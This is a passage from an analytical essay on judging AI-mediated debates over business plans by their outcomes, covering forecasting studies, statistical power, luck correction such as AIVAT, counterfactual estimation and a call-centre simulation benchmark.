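| Li and colleagues | Three agents with partly different documents | Brier score | 0.206 | 0.178 |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The improvement from 0.501 to 0.481 is small, equivalent to giving that outcome a probability of about 62% instead of 61%. It was the only one of Schneider and Schramm's four comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's difference could be due to chance. Their debates cost more than twice as much per question as the independent forecasts, and neither method beat the market price, which scored 0.152.

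The clearest gain came when each agent held documents that the others had not seen. When Li and colleagues gave every agent all the documents, the score worsened from 0.178 to 0.193, so only part of the gain over a single model came from the procedure itself. A third round of discussion also made the forecasts worse, with a score of 0.196. Further rounds had a similar effect in DIALECTIC.

These results suggest that discussion helps when someone contributes information the others lack, and does little when participants repeat evidence they all share. In a test of debate over plans, if the debaters have read a demand study that the judge has not, the judge may improve simply by learning what is in it. The judge working without a debate should therefore receive the same documents as the debaters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model, tools and basic instructions the same for a similar reason.

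Unlike debaters, who argue for opposing sides, the forecasters in these three studies were all trying to find the right answer, and no separate judge chose between them. None of the studies so far shows whether hearing a debate helps a judge pick better plans.

Management researchers began testing organised disagreement on people decades ago. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) compared how well people predicted after three kinds of advice: an expert's recommendation, a recommendation that a devil's advocate had attacked, and a debate between opposing views. According to Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, past research showed that groups performed better with either form of disagreement than with expert advice alone. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and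 Affective Responses*, however, describes earlier results as conflicting. In its experiment, people proposed strategies for a company described in a written case, so there was no later result to check the strategies against.

Discussion may also change few verdicts. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that panel discussion moves only 10% to 13% of research proposals across the funding line. If a debate leaves a verdict unchanged, the plan's outcome cannot show whether the debate improved the choice, so even a large sample may contain few informative cases.

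### What the outcome measures

A Series A round shows that later investors were convinced, which is some evidence of a sound business. But investors follow fashions, and a weak argument that impresses an AI evaluator may impress them too. A profitable company that needs no more money counts as a failure under DIALECTIC's rule. The fund's decision can also affect the result, because its money and contacts may help a company reach the next round. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe how the company would have done without that help.

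A stricter definition of success would select different companies. *VCBench* (2025), a set of 9,000 founder profiles, counts founders as successful only if their company was bought or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised over $500 million. Of the founders in the set, 9% qualify. A start-up that raised a modest Series A and then stalled would count as a success in DIALECTIC's data but not in VCBench's.

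Funds raised on Kickstarter measure how much backers were willing to pay for a product that often did not exist yet. They don't measure what it cost to make or whether the team delivered it, and Csaszar and colleagues call them an incomplete proxy for a venture's performance. Even with this single outcome, the scoring method changed who looked best. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so a few accounted for most of the money. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall but placed several of the largest projects near the top. Its first five picks raised 85% as much as the best possible five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks and an expected 19% for a random five. A fund that could back only five projects would have done better with the managers' ranking, although the best investor ordered more pairs correctly.

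Returns are closer to what an investor wants, but they are noisy. *LiveOption* (2026) tested AI agents trading options by removing one input or constraint at a time and comparing the results with matched runs with nothing removed. Across 684 runs, no change in returns was statistically significant, although the agents' behavior changed a great deal. Removing one set of market data cut their trades per session from 29.5 to 4.4. When they lost the record of their own holdings, their average largest loss rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, yet their mean return on options expiring the same day also rose. Someone who looked only at that mean might have concluded that losing the record improved their trading.

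The manufacturer's profit target for 2031 avoids some of these problems. It measures the money the company earns rather than other people's enthusiasm, and it subtracts the cost of the capital invested. But it covers only one year, so the plant's managers could reach it by postponing maintenance until 2032.

### Why use these measures anyway

The best argument for scoring by outcome is that a persuasive debater cannot change how a plan turned out. DIALECTIC's evaluator gave higher scores to arguments from later rounds, and GPT-5 gave higher grades to trading agents with elaborate prompts. Without funding records and share prices, the later rounds and the elaborate prompts would both have looked like improvements. Checking against outcomes matters most when training rewards debaters for winning.

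An imperfect measure can also rank judges correctly, provided that sound plans do better on it on average and its errors do not favour one judge. Suppose again that sound plans succeed 70% of the time and unsound plans 40%, and that every choice is between one of each. If a judge picks the sound plan in a share q of cases, the chosen plans succeed at a rate of

0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.3q.

When a judge is right 80% of the time, 64% of the chosen plans succeed, compared with 58% for a judge who is right 60% of the time. Luck reduces the 20-point difference in skill to a six-point difference in outcomes, but over enough plans the better judge still has the higher success rate. Testing both judges on the same plans makes the comparison fairer, because a recession or a boom then affects both records.

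Adding more plans to the test will not correct a measure that favours one judge. For example, if success is measured by funding, and start-ups in a fashionable industry raise money whether or not their plans are sound, a judge who prefers that industry will score well. Comparing the judges' choices within each industry and year should remove much of the advantage of a judge who merely follows fashion. Adding a measure with different faults, such as revenue, can also reduce the problem.

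## How many finished plans it takes to tell skill from luck

Over enough plans, the better judge will have the better record, but a company finishes only a few large plans each year. The number of plans needed to tell skill from luck depends on how skilled the judge is and how often the weaker plan does better by chance.

### How luck hides a judge's skill

Suppose a judge picks the sounder of two plans with probability a, and the sounder plan goes on to do better with probability q. The verdict can agree with the outcome in two ways. The judge may pick the sounder plan and see it win, which has probability aq, or luck may rescue a wrong verdict, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). Adding the two gives

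agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(q − 0.5).

If a = 0.8 and q = 0.6, agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A judge who is right four times out of five therefore agrees with the outcome only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who flips a coin and 60% for a perfect judge.

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the formula's result. A judge with a = 0.6 also reaches 56% agreement if q = 0.8, so the company can't tell from the record alone whether it has a good judge in an unpredictable business or a mediocre judge in a predictable one. To find out, it would need a separate estimate of q.

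The formula assumes that the company can see how both plans turned out. It also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of luck, so the sounder plan is as likely to turn out better when the judge rejects it as when the judge picks it.

### From agreement to a number of decisions

To find out whether a judge is better than a coin, the company could use a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. A coin would then pass 5% of the time, and the real judge would pass 80% of the time. If p is the judge's expected agreement, the number of decisions needed is approximately

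n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For p = 0.56, (0.823 + 0.418)/0.06 is about 20.7, and squaring it gives about 430 decisions. A company that makes ten such decisions a year would need 43 years.

If the sounder plan wins 90% of the time, agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Then (0.823 + 0.369)/0.24 is about 4.97, and squaring it and rounding up gives 25 decisions. The approximation is slightly too low for such small numbers, and an exact binomial calculation gives 28.

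Telling two judges apart is much harder. With expected agreements p₁ and p₂, each judge needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

At q = 0.6, a judge with a = 0.8 agrees with the outcome 56% of the time, and a judge with a = 0.7 agrees 54% of the time. The formula gives 6.18 × (0.2464 + 0.2484)/0.0004, or about 7,650 decisions per judge.

| Chance that the sounder plan does better (q) | Agreement when a = 0.8 | Decisions to tell this judge from a coin | Decisions per judge to tell a = 0.8 from a = 0.7 |
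|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56% | 430 | 7,650 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 105 | 1,850 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 46 | 780 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 25 | 400 |
| 1.0 | 80% | 15 | 230 |

Even with luck left out, as in the last row, comparing the two judges takes 230 decisions each. DIALECTIC's comparison with human investors uses six investments, fewer than any row requires.

Comparing two judges takes fewer pairs of plans if both judge the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree help tell which judge is better. At q = 0.6, the number needed falls from 7,650 decisions per judge to about 5,900 shared pairs if the judges make mistakes independently. If the better judge makes only some of the other's mistakes and no new ones, about 1,500 pairs are enough.

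The assumption that errors are independent of luck probably makes these figures too high. When one plan is much sounder than the other, the judge is more likely to notice and the sounder plan is more likely to win. Suppose half of the choices are easy, with a = 0.95 and q = 0.7, and half are hard, with a = 0.65 and q = 0.5. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.6, but agreement is 68% on the easy choices and 50% on the hard ones, or 59% overall. The company then needs about 190 decisions instead of 430.

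These figures are too low because they assume that the company sees the results of both plans. In the earlier example, sound plans succeeded 70% of the time and unsound ones 40%. If the company saw both results, exactly one plan would succeed in 54% of pairs, and it would be the sound one in 78% of those. It would take about 100 pairs to tell a judge with a = 0.8 from a coin flip. If the company sees only the results of the plans it carries out, it has to compare the judge's success rate of 64% with the coin's 55%, which takes about 185 decisions and requires already knowing the 55%.

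Researchers who study whole companies have the same difficulty. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* covers more than 25,000 companies over 45 years and identifies fewer than 350 whose performance the researchers could distinguish from randomness. A company needed at least ten years in the top 10% to stand out.

### The same calculation for forecasters

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, worked out how many forecasts it takes to show that an AI agent is better than a prediction market. Their agents give probabilities for events traded on Polymarket. An agent's edge, α, is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance and the agent says 80%. The agent gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 if it doesn't.

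For an event with true probability r, market price b and forecast p, the variance of this gain is 4r(1 − r)(b − p)². An agent that departs further from the market therefore has a noisier score, and one that copies the market always scores exactly zero, which reveals nothing about its skill. With the same 5% test and 80% power, the agent needs at least

n = [(1.645 + 0.842)/α]² × 4r(1 − r) × (b − p)²

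forecasts, with the last two terms averaged over all events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume even odds and a typical departure of 15 percentage points. An edge of 0.02 then takes (2.487/0.02)² × 0.0225, or 348 forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392.

The fourfold increase assumes the departure stays at 15 points. If an agent's probabilities are exactly right, its expected edge equals its average squared departure from the market, so an edge of 0.01 corresponds to departures of about 10 points, and the agent would need only about 620 forecasts. The figure of 1,392 applies to an agent that departs from the market by more than its knowledge justifies.

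Small edges are hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated three agents that had information about the true probabilities and made about 350 forecasts each. All three beat the market, by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the results was statistically significant. By the paper's formula, detecting an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567 forecasts.

The manufacturer has no market price for its second plant, so it could use the success rate of similar past plans as the baseline. That would probably be easier to beat than a market. A judge may also give several forecasts for each plan, so 350 forecasts could come from fewer than 350 plans. However, both this formula and the one for verdicts assume that results are independent, and forecasts about the same plant are not.

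### Plans that share their luck

A recession can make a whole year's expansion plans fail together. If the judge had recommended all of them, the company would see a long list of wrong verdicts with a single cause. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If the average correlation between any two results is ρ, then n results are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here a result is whether a verdict agreed with the outcome. With a correlation of only 0.05, 430 decisions in one market are worth 430/22.45, or about 19. Adding more decisions in that market hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20. If the company instead spreads the 430 decisions over 43 unrelated markets, with ten in each, they are worth about 297.

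*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) studies a similar limit in surveys of economic forecasters. It treats forecasters like shares in a portfolio and examines how quickly the benefit of adding another forecaster shrinks.

The correlation is strongest for a judge with a consistent leaning. A judge that always prefers expansion will look skilled in a boom and unskilled in a recession. If a judge favours expansion in some cases and caution in others, a recession will make some of its verdicts look right and others wrong, and the effects partly cancel. A company should check what kinds of plans a judge favoured before treating a good year as evidence of skill.

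Results can also be linked over time, because success provides money and reputation for the next attempt. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, give an example in which half of the agents are of high quality. High-quality agents succeed 60% of the time at first and low-quality agents 40%. After one success, the extra resources raise these rates to 70% and 59.5%. An agent that has succeeded once has a 60% chance of being of high quality, and one that has succeeded twice has a chance of

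(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.595) = 63.8%.

If the first success had not affected the second, the figure would have been 69%. The second success adds little evidence of quality because almost every agent with those resources does well. Failure lowers the success rates to 50% for high-quality agents and 20% for low-quality ones, so an agent that fails and then succeeds has a 62.5% chance of being high-quality, nearly as high as after two successes. If low-quality agents succeeded only 5% of the time after a failure, that chance would be 87%.

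Denrell and colleagues found a similar pattern among Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League. Players the country's junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned higher salaries than those it had selected. For the manufacturer, this means a profitable plant makes the judge's next recommendation easier to carry out, so the next success is weaker evidence that the judge was right.

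### Why a spectacular success can signal poor judgment

A judge's most impressive success may be weaker evidence of skill than hundreds of ordinary results. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and compared it with two laboratory experiments and with professional economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

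Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the evidence seldom predicts one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme outcomes, and so are more likely to be right when one happens.

Judging forecasters only on products that became hits can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose demand for new products is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a market study reports each product's demand plus a random error, also with variance 1. The best forecast is half the reported figure, because half of the variation in the reports is noise. A forecaster who overreacts uses the whole figure. Over all products, the overreacting forecaster's average squared error is 1, and the careful forecaster's is 0.5. But for hits with a demand of 2, the overreacting forecaster's average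 squared error is still 1, while the careful forecaster's is 1.25.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) found the same reversal in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, using a deliberately biased forecast. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with one that was always 2.5 higher. The ideal forecast had an average error of 0.64, against 2.51 for the exaggerated one. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, at 1.16 against 1.35.

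Denrell and Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes how one forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall.

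A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations pointed out a weakness in the survey evidence. According to the post, the study counted how often forecasters made predictions more than 20% away from the average when the outcome was also that far away. This measure had a 0.53 correlation with a forecaster's average error. But people who often make extreme predictions tend to score high on the measure and also have large errors, so some of the correlation comes from how the study defined the measure. The post also objected that the study used only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The survey is therefore more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measure of the effect's size.

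A judge's extreme successes are still good evidence of skill if it rarely makes bold predictions and is usually right when it does. A company can check this only by counting the bold predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting cases by outcome produces the reversal, while sorting them by forecast avoids it. The manufacturer can therefore look separately at all the plans to which the judge gave a 90% chance of success, but it can't do the same with the plans that made a fortune.

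A judge may also have a spectacular record because it prefers risky plans. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model from 1991 in which the winners of intense competition are mainly those who took the most risk. A judge that favours risky plans will account for more of a company's greatest successes and failures than an equally skilled judge that favours safe ones.

Choosing the best of many judges creates a similar problem. If a company tests one coin-flipping judge on 25 decisions, the judge has about a 2% chance of agreeing with 18 or more outcomes. If it tests ten such judges, the chance that at least one does is about 20%. The company should therefore test the winner again on new decisions, where a lucky judge's record will tend to fall towards 50%.

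### Pooling many small decisions

The most obvious remedy is to collect more decisions. A company that builds one plant every five years may choose between suppliers, advertisements or shop layouts every week. These choices produce results within months, and the company can sometimes try both options in different places, though some places then get the option it thinks is worse.

A good record on small choices may not carry over to large ones. A judge could be excellent at comparing suppliers' prices and poor at predicting what competitors will do in four years. The same economy also affects all the small choices made in a given year, so a year's worth of them may provide only a few dozen independent tests.

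Companies could also pool their decisions. If hundreds of them used the same AI model to judge debates, kept records at the time of each decision, and shared the results, they could reach 430 decisions much sooner than any of them could alone. They would have to use the same version of the model and agree on how to measure success, and results from companies in one industry would still be affected by the same booms and recessions.

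### Subtracting shared shocks

Another remedy is to make each result less noisy. If the plant loses sales in a recession that also hurts every other manufacturer, the company can adjust for the industry's bad year. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general form as

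corrected result = v − c(w − ω),

where v is the observed result, w is a related quantity such as the industry's growth, ω is the value that people should have expected for w, and c is the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the plant adds $8 million to profit in 2031, the industry grows four percentage points less than expected, and each point of growth is worth $1 million to the plant. The corrected result is 8 − 1 × (−4) = $12 million, which just reaches the target in the manufacturer's record. If each point were worth only $0.9 million, the corrected result would be $11.6 million, which misses the target.

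With the best choice of c, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.6 removes 36% of the variance and reduces the number of decisions needed from 430 to about 275. A correlation of 0.9 would remove 81%, but no industry average is likely to track a single plant that closely.

The correction can also remove some of the judge's skill. If the debaters argued over whether a recession was coming, and the judge chose plan A because the judge expected growth, a recession is evidence against the verdict, and subtracting its effect would excuse the mistake. The company should therefore subtract only shocks that the judge could not reasonably have foreseen, and it has to decide which those are before they happen. If the company can see both plans' results, it also doesn't need to subtract a shock that hits both equally, because the shock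 cancels in the comparison.

### Removing known luck, as in poker

Poker researchers have taken this idea furthest, because they know the exact probability of every card. In a 2015 match, four professional players beat the program Claudico over 80,000 hands in seven days. They won by more than nine big blinds (compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a way to get more information from each hand.

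AIVAT estimates how much each possible card would be worth to a player, then compares the value of the card that came up with the average. Suppose a good card has a 25% chance and is worth 10 chips, and any other card is worth −2 chips. The average is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 chip. If the good card comes up, AIVAT subtracts 9 chips from the player's result, and otherwise it adds 3. Over many hands the corrections average to zero, since 0.25 × (−9) + 0.75 × 3 = 0.

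This remains true even if the card values are wrong, as long as the probabilities are right and nobody chose the values to fit the results. Inaccurate values only make the method less effective. Good poker players partly randomise their actions, so AIVAT applies the same correction to the choices of any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over the other private cards that player could have held.

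Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It cut the standard deviation of the result from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, so the same precision would take about a tenth as many hands. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards cut it to 21.3, which saves about a third of the hands. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing one player's strategy. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, uses a version that reduces the variance about thirtyfold, making 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 without it.

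If differences between plans' results follow a normal distribution, a tenfold reduction in variance would raise q from 0.6 to about 0.79, and the company would need about 50 decisions instead of 430 to test a judge. The correction can also reverse a conclusion. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in a match against five human players at a time, but Kim and Sandholm report that AIVAT showed it to be better than the humans.

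Businesses rarely know the probabilities so precisely. Suppose the second plant is on a coast, and the manufacturer estimates a 5% chance of a damaging storm that would cost $8 million, for an expected loss of $0.4 million. If a storm comes, the manufacturer adds back $7.6 million to the plant's result, and if none comes, it subtracts $0.4 million. These corrections average to zero if the chance really is 5%. If it is 10%, they add an average of $0.4 million, and a judge that prefers coastal sites will look better than it is. The manufacturer would have even less idea of the probability of a new competitor arriving or fashions changing.

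Kim and Sandholm also show that choosing the corrections after seeing the results can produce false findings. Using 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match, they adjusted the estimated card values to make the corrected results as consistent as possible. All the players then appeared to win about two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings in poker come from the others. That rate is also about 20 times one that poker players already consider immense. With other adjustments, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence either that a player had won or that the same player had lost. They conclude that researchers must fix the values before seeing the data.

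The manufacturer would therefore write the list of shocks, their probabilities and the size of each correction into the decision-time record. Otherwise its managers are likely to correct only for bad luck. In *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of management research on luck, Liu and De Rond (2016) observe that people recognise bad luck in failures but not necessarily good luck in successes. The plant's managers would remember to add back the cost of a trade ban after a bad year, but they might not think to subtract the sales that came from a rival's bankruptcy after a good one.

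## Estimating what the rejected plan would have done

Correcting for luck improves the evidence only about the plan the company carried out. Suppose the second plant adds $14 million to operating profit in 2031, $2 million above the target. Under the rules in the decision-time record, this result counts in favour of the verdict regardless of whether the licence would have added $9 million or $18 million.

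Statisticians write the two possible results as Y_A and Y_B. Choosing plan A was worth Y_A − Y_B to the company, but nobody observes Y_B, the counterfactual outcome. The plant's success therefore proves little about the choice. The judge forecast a 60% chance that the plant would reach the target and a 45% chance that the licence would. If the two results are independent, then when the plant reaches the target, there is a 45% chance that the licence would have reached it too. A booming market would help both plans, which raises that chance.

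The company can still estimate what rejected plans would have done. It can sometimes carry out the plan its judge rejected, look at companies that chose differently, or simulate both plans.

### Reversing some verdicts at random

For choices that the judge considers close, the manufacturer could hold a lottery that usually selects the plan the judge favoured but sometimes selects the rejected one. Because only chance determines which rejected plans are carried out, their outcomes are a fair sample of what the rejected plans would have done. This assumes that managers cannot overrule the lottery and that they work as hard on a plan the judge rejected as on one it favoured.

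Let Y be 1 if the plan the company carried out succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let p be the chance the lottery gave to that plan. The estimated success rate of the favoured plans is

favoured rate = Σ(Y/p) / Σ(1/p),

with both sums taken over the decisions in which the company followed the verdict. The same formula, applied to the reversed decisions, gives the rate for the rejected plans. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A plan that had a one in ten chance of going ahead counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar plans that did not.

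The weights matter when the lottery gives different odds to different cases. Suppose the company decides 100 close choices by coin toss and follows the verdict 90% of the time in 100 clearer ones.

| | Close choices | Clearer choices |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured plans carried out | 50, of which 20 succeed | 90, of which 72 succeed |
| Rejected plans carried out | 50, of which 15 succeed | 10, of which 5 succeed |

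A simple count gives the favoured plans a success rate of 92/140, or 66%, and the rejected plans 20/60, or 33%. The gap between these rates exaggerates the judge's skill, because either plan was more likely to succeed when the choice was clearer, and the company seldom reversed those choices. With weights, the favoured plans' rate is (20/0.5 + 72/0.9)/200 = 60% and the rejected plans' rate is (15/0.5 + 5/0.1)/200 = 40%. The weighted estimates are less precise, since one more success among the ten reversed clearer choices would raise the rejected plans' rate by five points.

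If the company instead follows the verdict with the same probability f in every case, the number of decisions it needs for the usual one-sided 5% test with 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.6 × 0.4/f + 0.4 × 0.6/(1 − f)] / (0.6 − 0.4)².

| Share of verdicts followed | Decisions needed | Reversals | Successes given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 74 | 15 |
| 80% | 230 | 46 | 9 |
| 90% | 410 | 41 | 8 |
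| 99% | 3,750 | 37 | 7 |

Each reversal lowers the chance of success by 20 points, so an even split gives the fastest answer but loses about twice as many successes as following the verdict 90% of the time. The company needs at least 37 reversals, however rarely it reverses a verdict. These figures also assume dividing by the sum of the weights. A simpler version divides by the total number of decisions, and would take about 715 decisions when the company follows the verdict 90% of the time and 303 at an even split.

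A company that reversed only close choices would learn little about clearer ones. As *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out, past records contain no information about the results of options nobody ever chose. Its method fills the gap by assuming that the average difference between two options is the same in every kind of case. That assumption would be wrong in the example above, where the favoured plan's advantage is 10 points in close choices and 30 in clearer ones.

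The lottery also should not include every conceivable plan. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 possible actions, where the aim is to estimate the value of choosing among the best ten. When the lottery gave all 10,000 the same chance and the sample was small, many estimates were close to zero or one. The example's alternative is to draw only from the ten actions that look best on rough estimates. The manufacturer could similarly limit its lottery to plans that someone on the board would defend.

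The same kind of lottery is needed in decision markets, where experts bet on what each option would lead to and an organiser uses the bets to choose. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that such a market rewards honest forecasts if and only if the organiser chooses at random and gives every option some chance. Without the lottery, nobody can score the forecasts for rejected options, and an expert may gain by steering the organiser towards whichever plan is easiest to predict. An inferior option's chance can be tiny, but its score must then be multiplied to compensate, by a hundred if the chance is 1%. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), tiny chances make the rewards highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses.

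Some institutions already accept lotteries for important decisions. The British Academy began using partial randomisation to award its Small Research Grants in 2022 and extended the trial to a second grant programme in 2024. It wanted to save assessors work and reduce bias, not to find out whether the assessors' choices were good. A board might agree to a lottery between two packaging suppliers, but is unlikely to agree to one over a $35 million plant.

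### Randomising the advice instead

Directors who refuse to carry out a plan they think is worse may still agree to let a researcher randomize the advice they receive. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomizing advice to address the "selective labels problem", in which decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes anyone sees. The researcher shows the decision-maker an AI recommendation in a random selection of cases, and the decision-maker is free to ignore it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this design with court judges, who received a risk assessment in only some cases.

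The manufacturer could hold a debate on every choice but show the directors the verdict in only half of them. If choices made with the verdict succeed more often, the debates are helping. But a verdict can make a difference only when it changes the directors' minds. Suppose it does so in one case out of five and raises the chance of success in those cases by 20 percentage points. The overall success rate then rises by only four points. With success rates near 50%, the company would need about 1,930 decisions with the verdict and as many without to detect that increase.

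*Triage Score* also assumes, for simplicity, that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. That may not be true of a board. A director who has read ten debates about expansion will probably remember some of the arguments when making an eleventh expansion decision without a debate.

### Companies that chose differently

The manufacturer builds one plant, so it can't learn much from a lottery of its own. It can instead estimate Y_B from the results of similar manufacturers that licensed their designs. This assumes that the manufacturer would have done about as well from licensing as they did, which is often false because companies choose the plan that suits them.

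For example, suppose there are 100 strong companies and 100 weak ones. Strong companies reach their target 70% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, whichever plan they choose. If 80 of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones build a plant and the rest license, the builders succeed 62% of the time and the licensors 38%. Building seems to add 24 percentage points, although it has no effect. Comparing strong companies only with other strong companies would remove the error, but the strength may lie in something outsiders cannot measure, such as the quality of the managers.

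*Accounting for Endogeneity When Assessing Strategy Performance* found what looks like the same error in research on a similar choice, whether to enter a foreign market by building a new operation or buying an existing one. New operations seemed to survive longer, as earlier research had also found. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for companies choosing the method that suited them.

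Statistical corrections of this kind can mislead. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, examined Heckman's two-step method, which first models who chooses which plan and then adjusts the results. To work well, the method needs a factor that influences the choice but does not otherwise affect the outcome. A temporary freeze on factory permits might qualify, if it pushed some companies into licensing without affecting how well a licence sold. Of 165 relevant papers in leading journals, only 54 claimed to have such a factor. In Wolfolds and Siegel's simulations, using the method without one often gave less reliable results than making no correction.

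A better comparison is with a company that wanted to do the same thing and was prevented. In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2012) studied takeover contests in which at least two companies bid for the same target. They used the losing bidders' later results to estimate how the winners would have done without the merger. Their main sample covered US contests from 1985 to 2012, with 112 winners and 121 losers. The two groups' share prices moved closely together in the three years before the contest, but over the three years afterwards the winners' shares underperformed the losers' by 24%.

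The researchers would have missed this without comparing the winners to the losers, because the winners' own long-run returns, measured against standard benchmarks, were slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stock market's reaction on the day of the announcement did not predict the later gap either, which is a reason for caution about using an early market reaction as the outcome.

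The comparison still assumes that winners and losers are alike apart from the merger. A bidder may drop out because it has learned something discouraging about the target, or because its managers are more cautious, and cautious managers may do better anyway. Malmendier and colleagues also stress that they can't draw conclusions about mergers with a single bidder. Their figure is an average over more than a hundred contests, and the share prices of one winner and one loser can diverge for many reasons besides the merger.

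### RehearsalBench: two plans, the same calls

A simulator can run both plans. *RehearsalBench*, from November 2026, did this with call centres at 14 fictional banks. Mika Siddiqui of the company Afterflow and Tharaka Perera, an independent contributor, built the simulator from a real bank's call records for January to June 1999. It reproduced the overall results in the same bank's records for the rest of that year and in another bank's records from 2001 to 2003.

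In the simulator, customers call at random times and hang up if they wait too long. Some then call again. Every plan faces the same 200 randomly generated sequences of calls, each lasting 13 weeks, so a Monday that is busy under one plan is busy under all of them. This removes much of the luck from the comparison. If the results under each of two plans have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, that is a tenth of what it would be if each plan faced separately generated calls.

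Siddiqui and Perera tested ten AI models, running each one twice at each bank. In each run, the model read 26 weeks of management reports and then chose a plan. At one bank, the finance team wanted to cut the payroll by 10%. GPT-6 Astra found that 15,957 weekday calls between 9 p.m. and midnight had reached a recorded announcement because nobody was on duty. It declined to promise the cut and moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peaks. This improved the bank's result by $156,683 over the 13 weeks compared with no change.

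In a separate conversation, each model then forecast the effects of a list of changes that was the same for every model. On average, every model predicted the direction of every effect correctly, even for changes that made things worse, but all of them overstated the size of three effects.

| Change | Effect in the simulator | Range of the models' average forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Calls 8.6 seconds shorter | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds shorter |
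| Offering to call customers back | Waits 0.2 seconds shorter | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds shorter |
| AI voice agent | Repeat contacts up 0.10 percentage points | Up 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points |

The roughly fivefold error for the voice agent is measured against the simulator and may not apply to real voice agents. The old records contain no calls handled by AI, so Siddiqui and Perera had to supply the voice agent's effects themselves. They took some from published figures, such as a customer survey by the research firm Gartner, and assumed wide ranges where nobody had published a measurement. If real voice agents annoy customers more than the simulated one does, the models' forecasts could be closer to the truth. The estimated effects of changing the staff roster or opening hours are more reliable, because they follow from the queue model.

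Siddiqui and Perera suspect that the models treated sales material in the test as accurate, although it exaggerated what the products could do. They have not tested this, and they note that it explains the exaggerated benefits better than the exaggerated rise in repeat contacts.

No model explicitly recommended leaving things as they were, even at the two banks where no plan reliably did better than making no change. A debate between a plant and a licence also omits the option of doing neither, unless someone argues for it.

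### Does a realistic simulator get the difference right?

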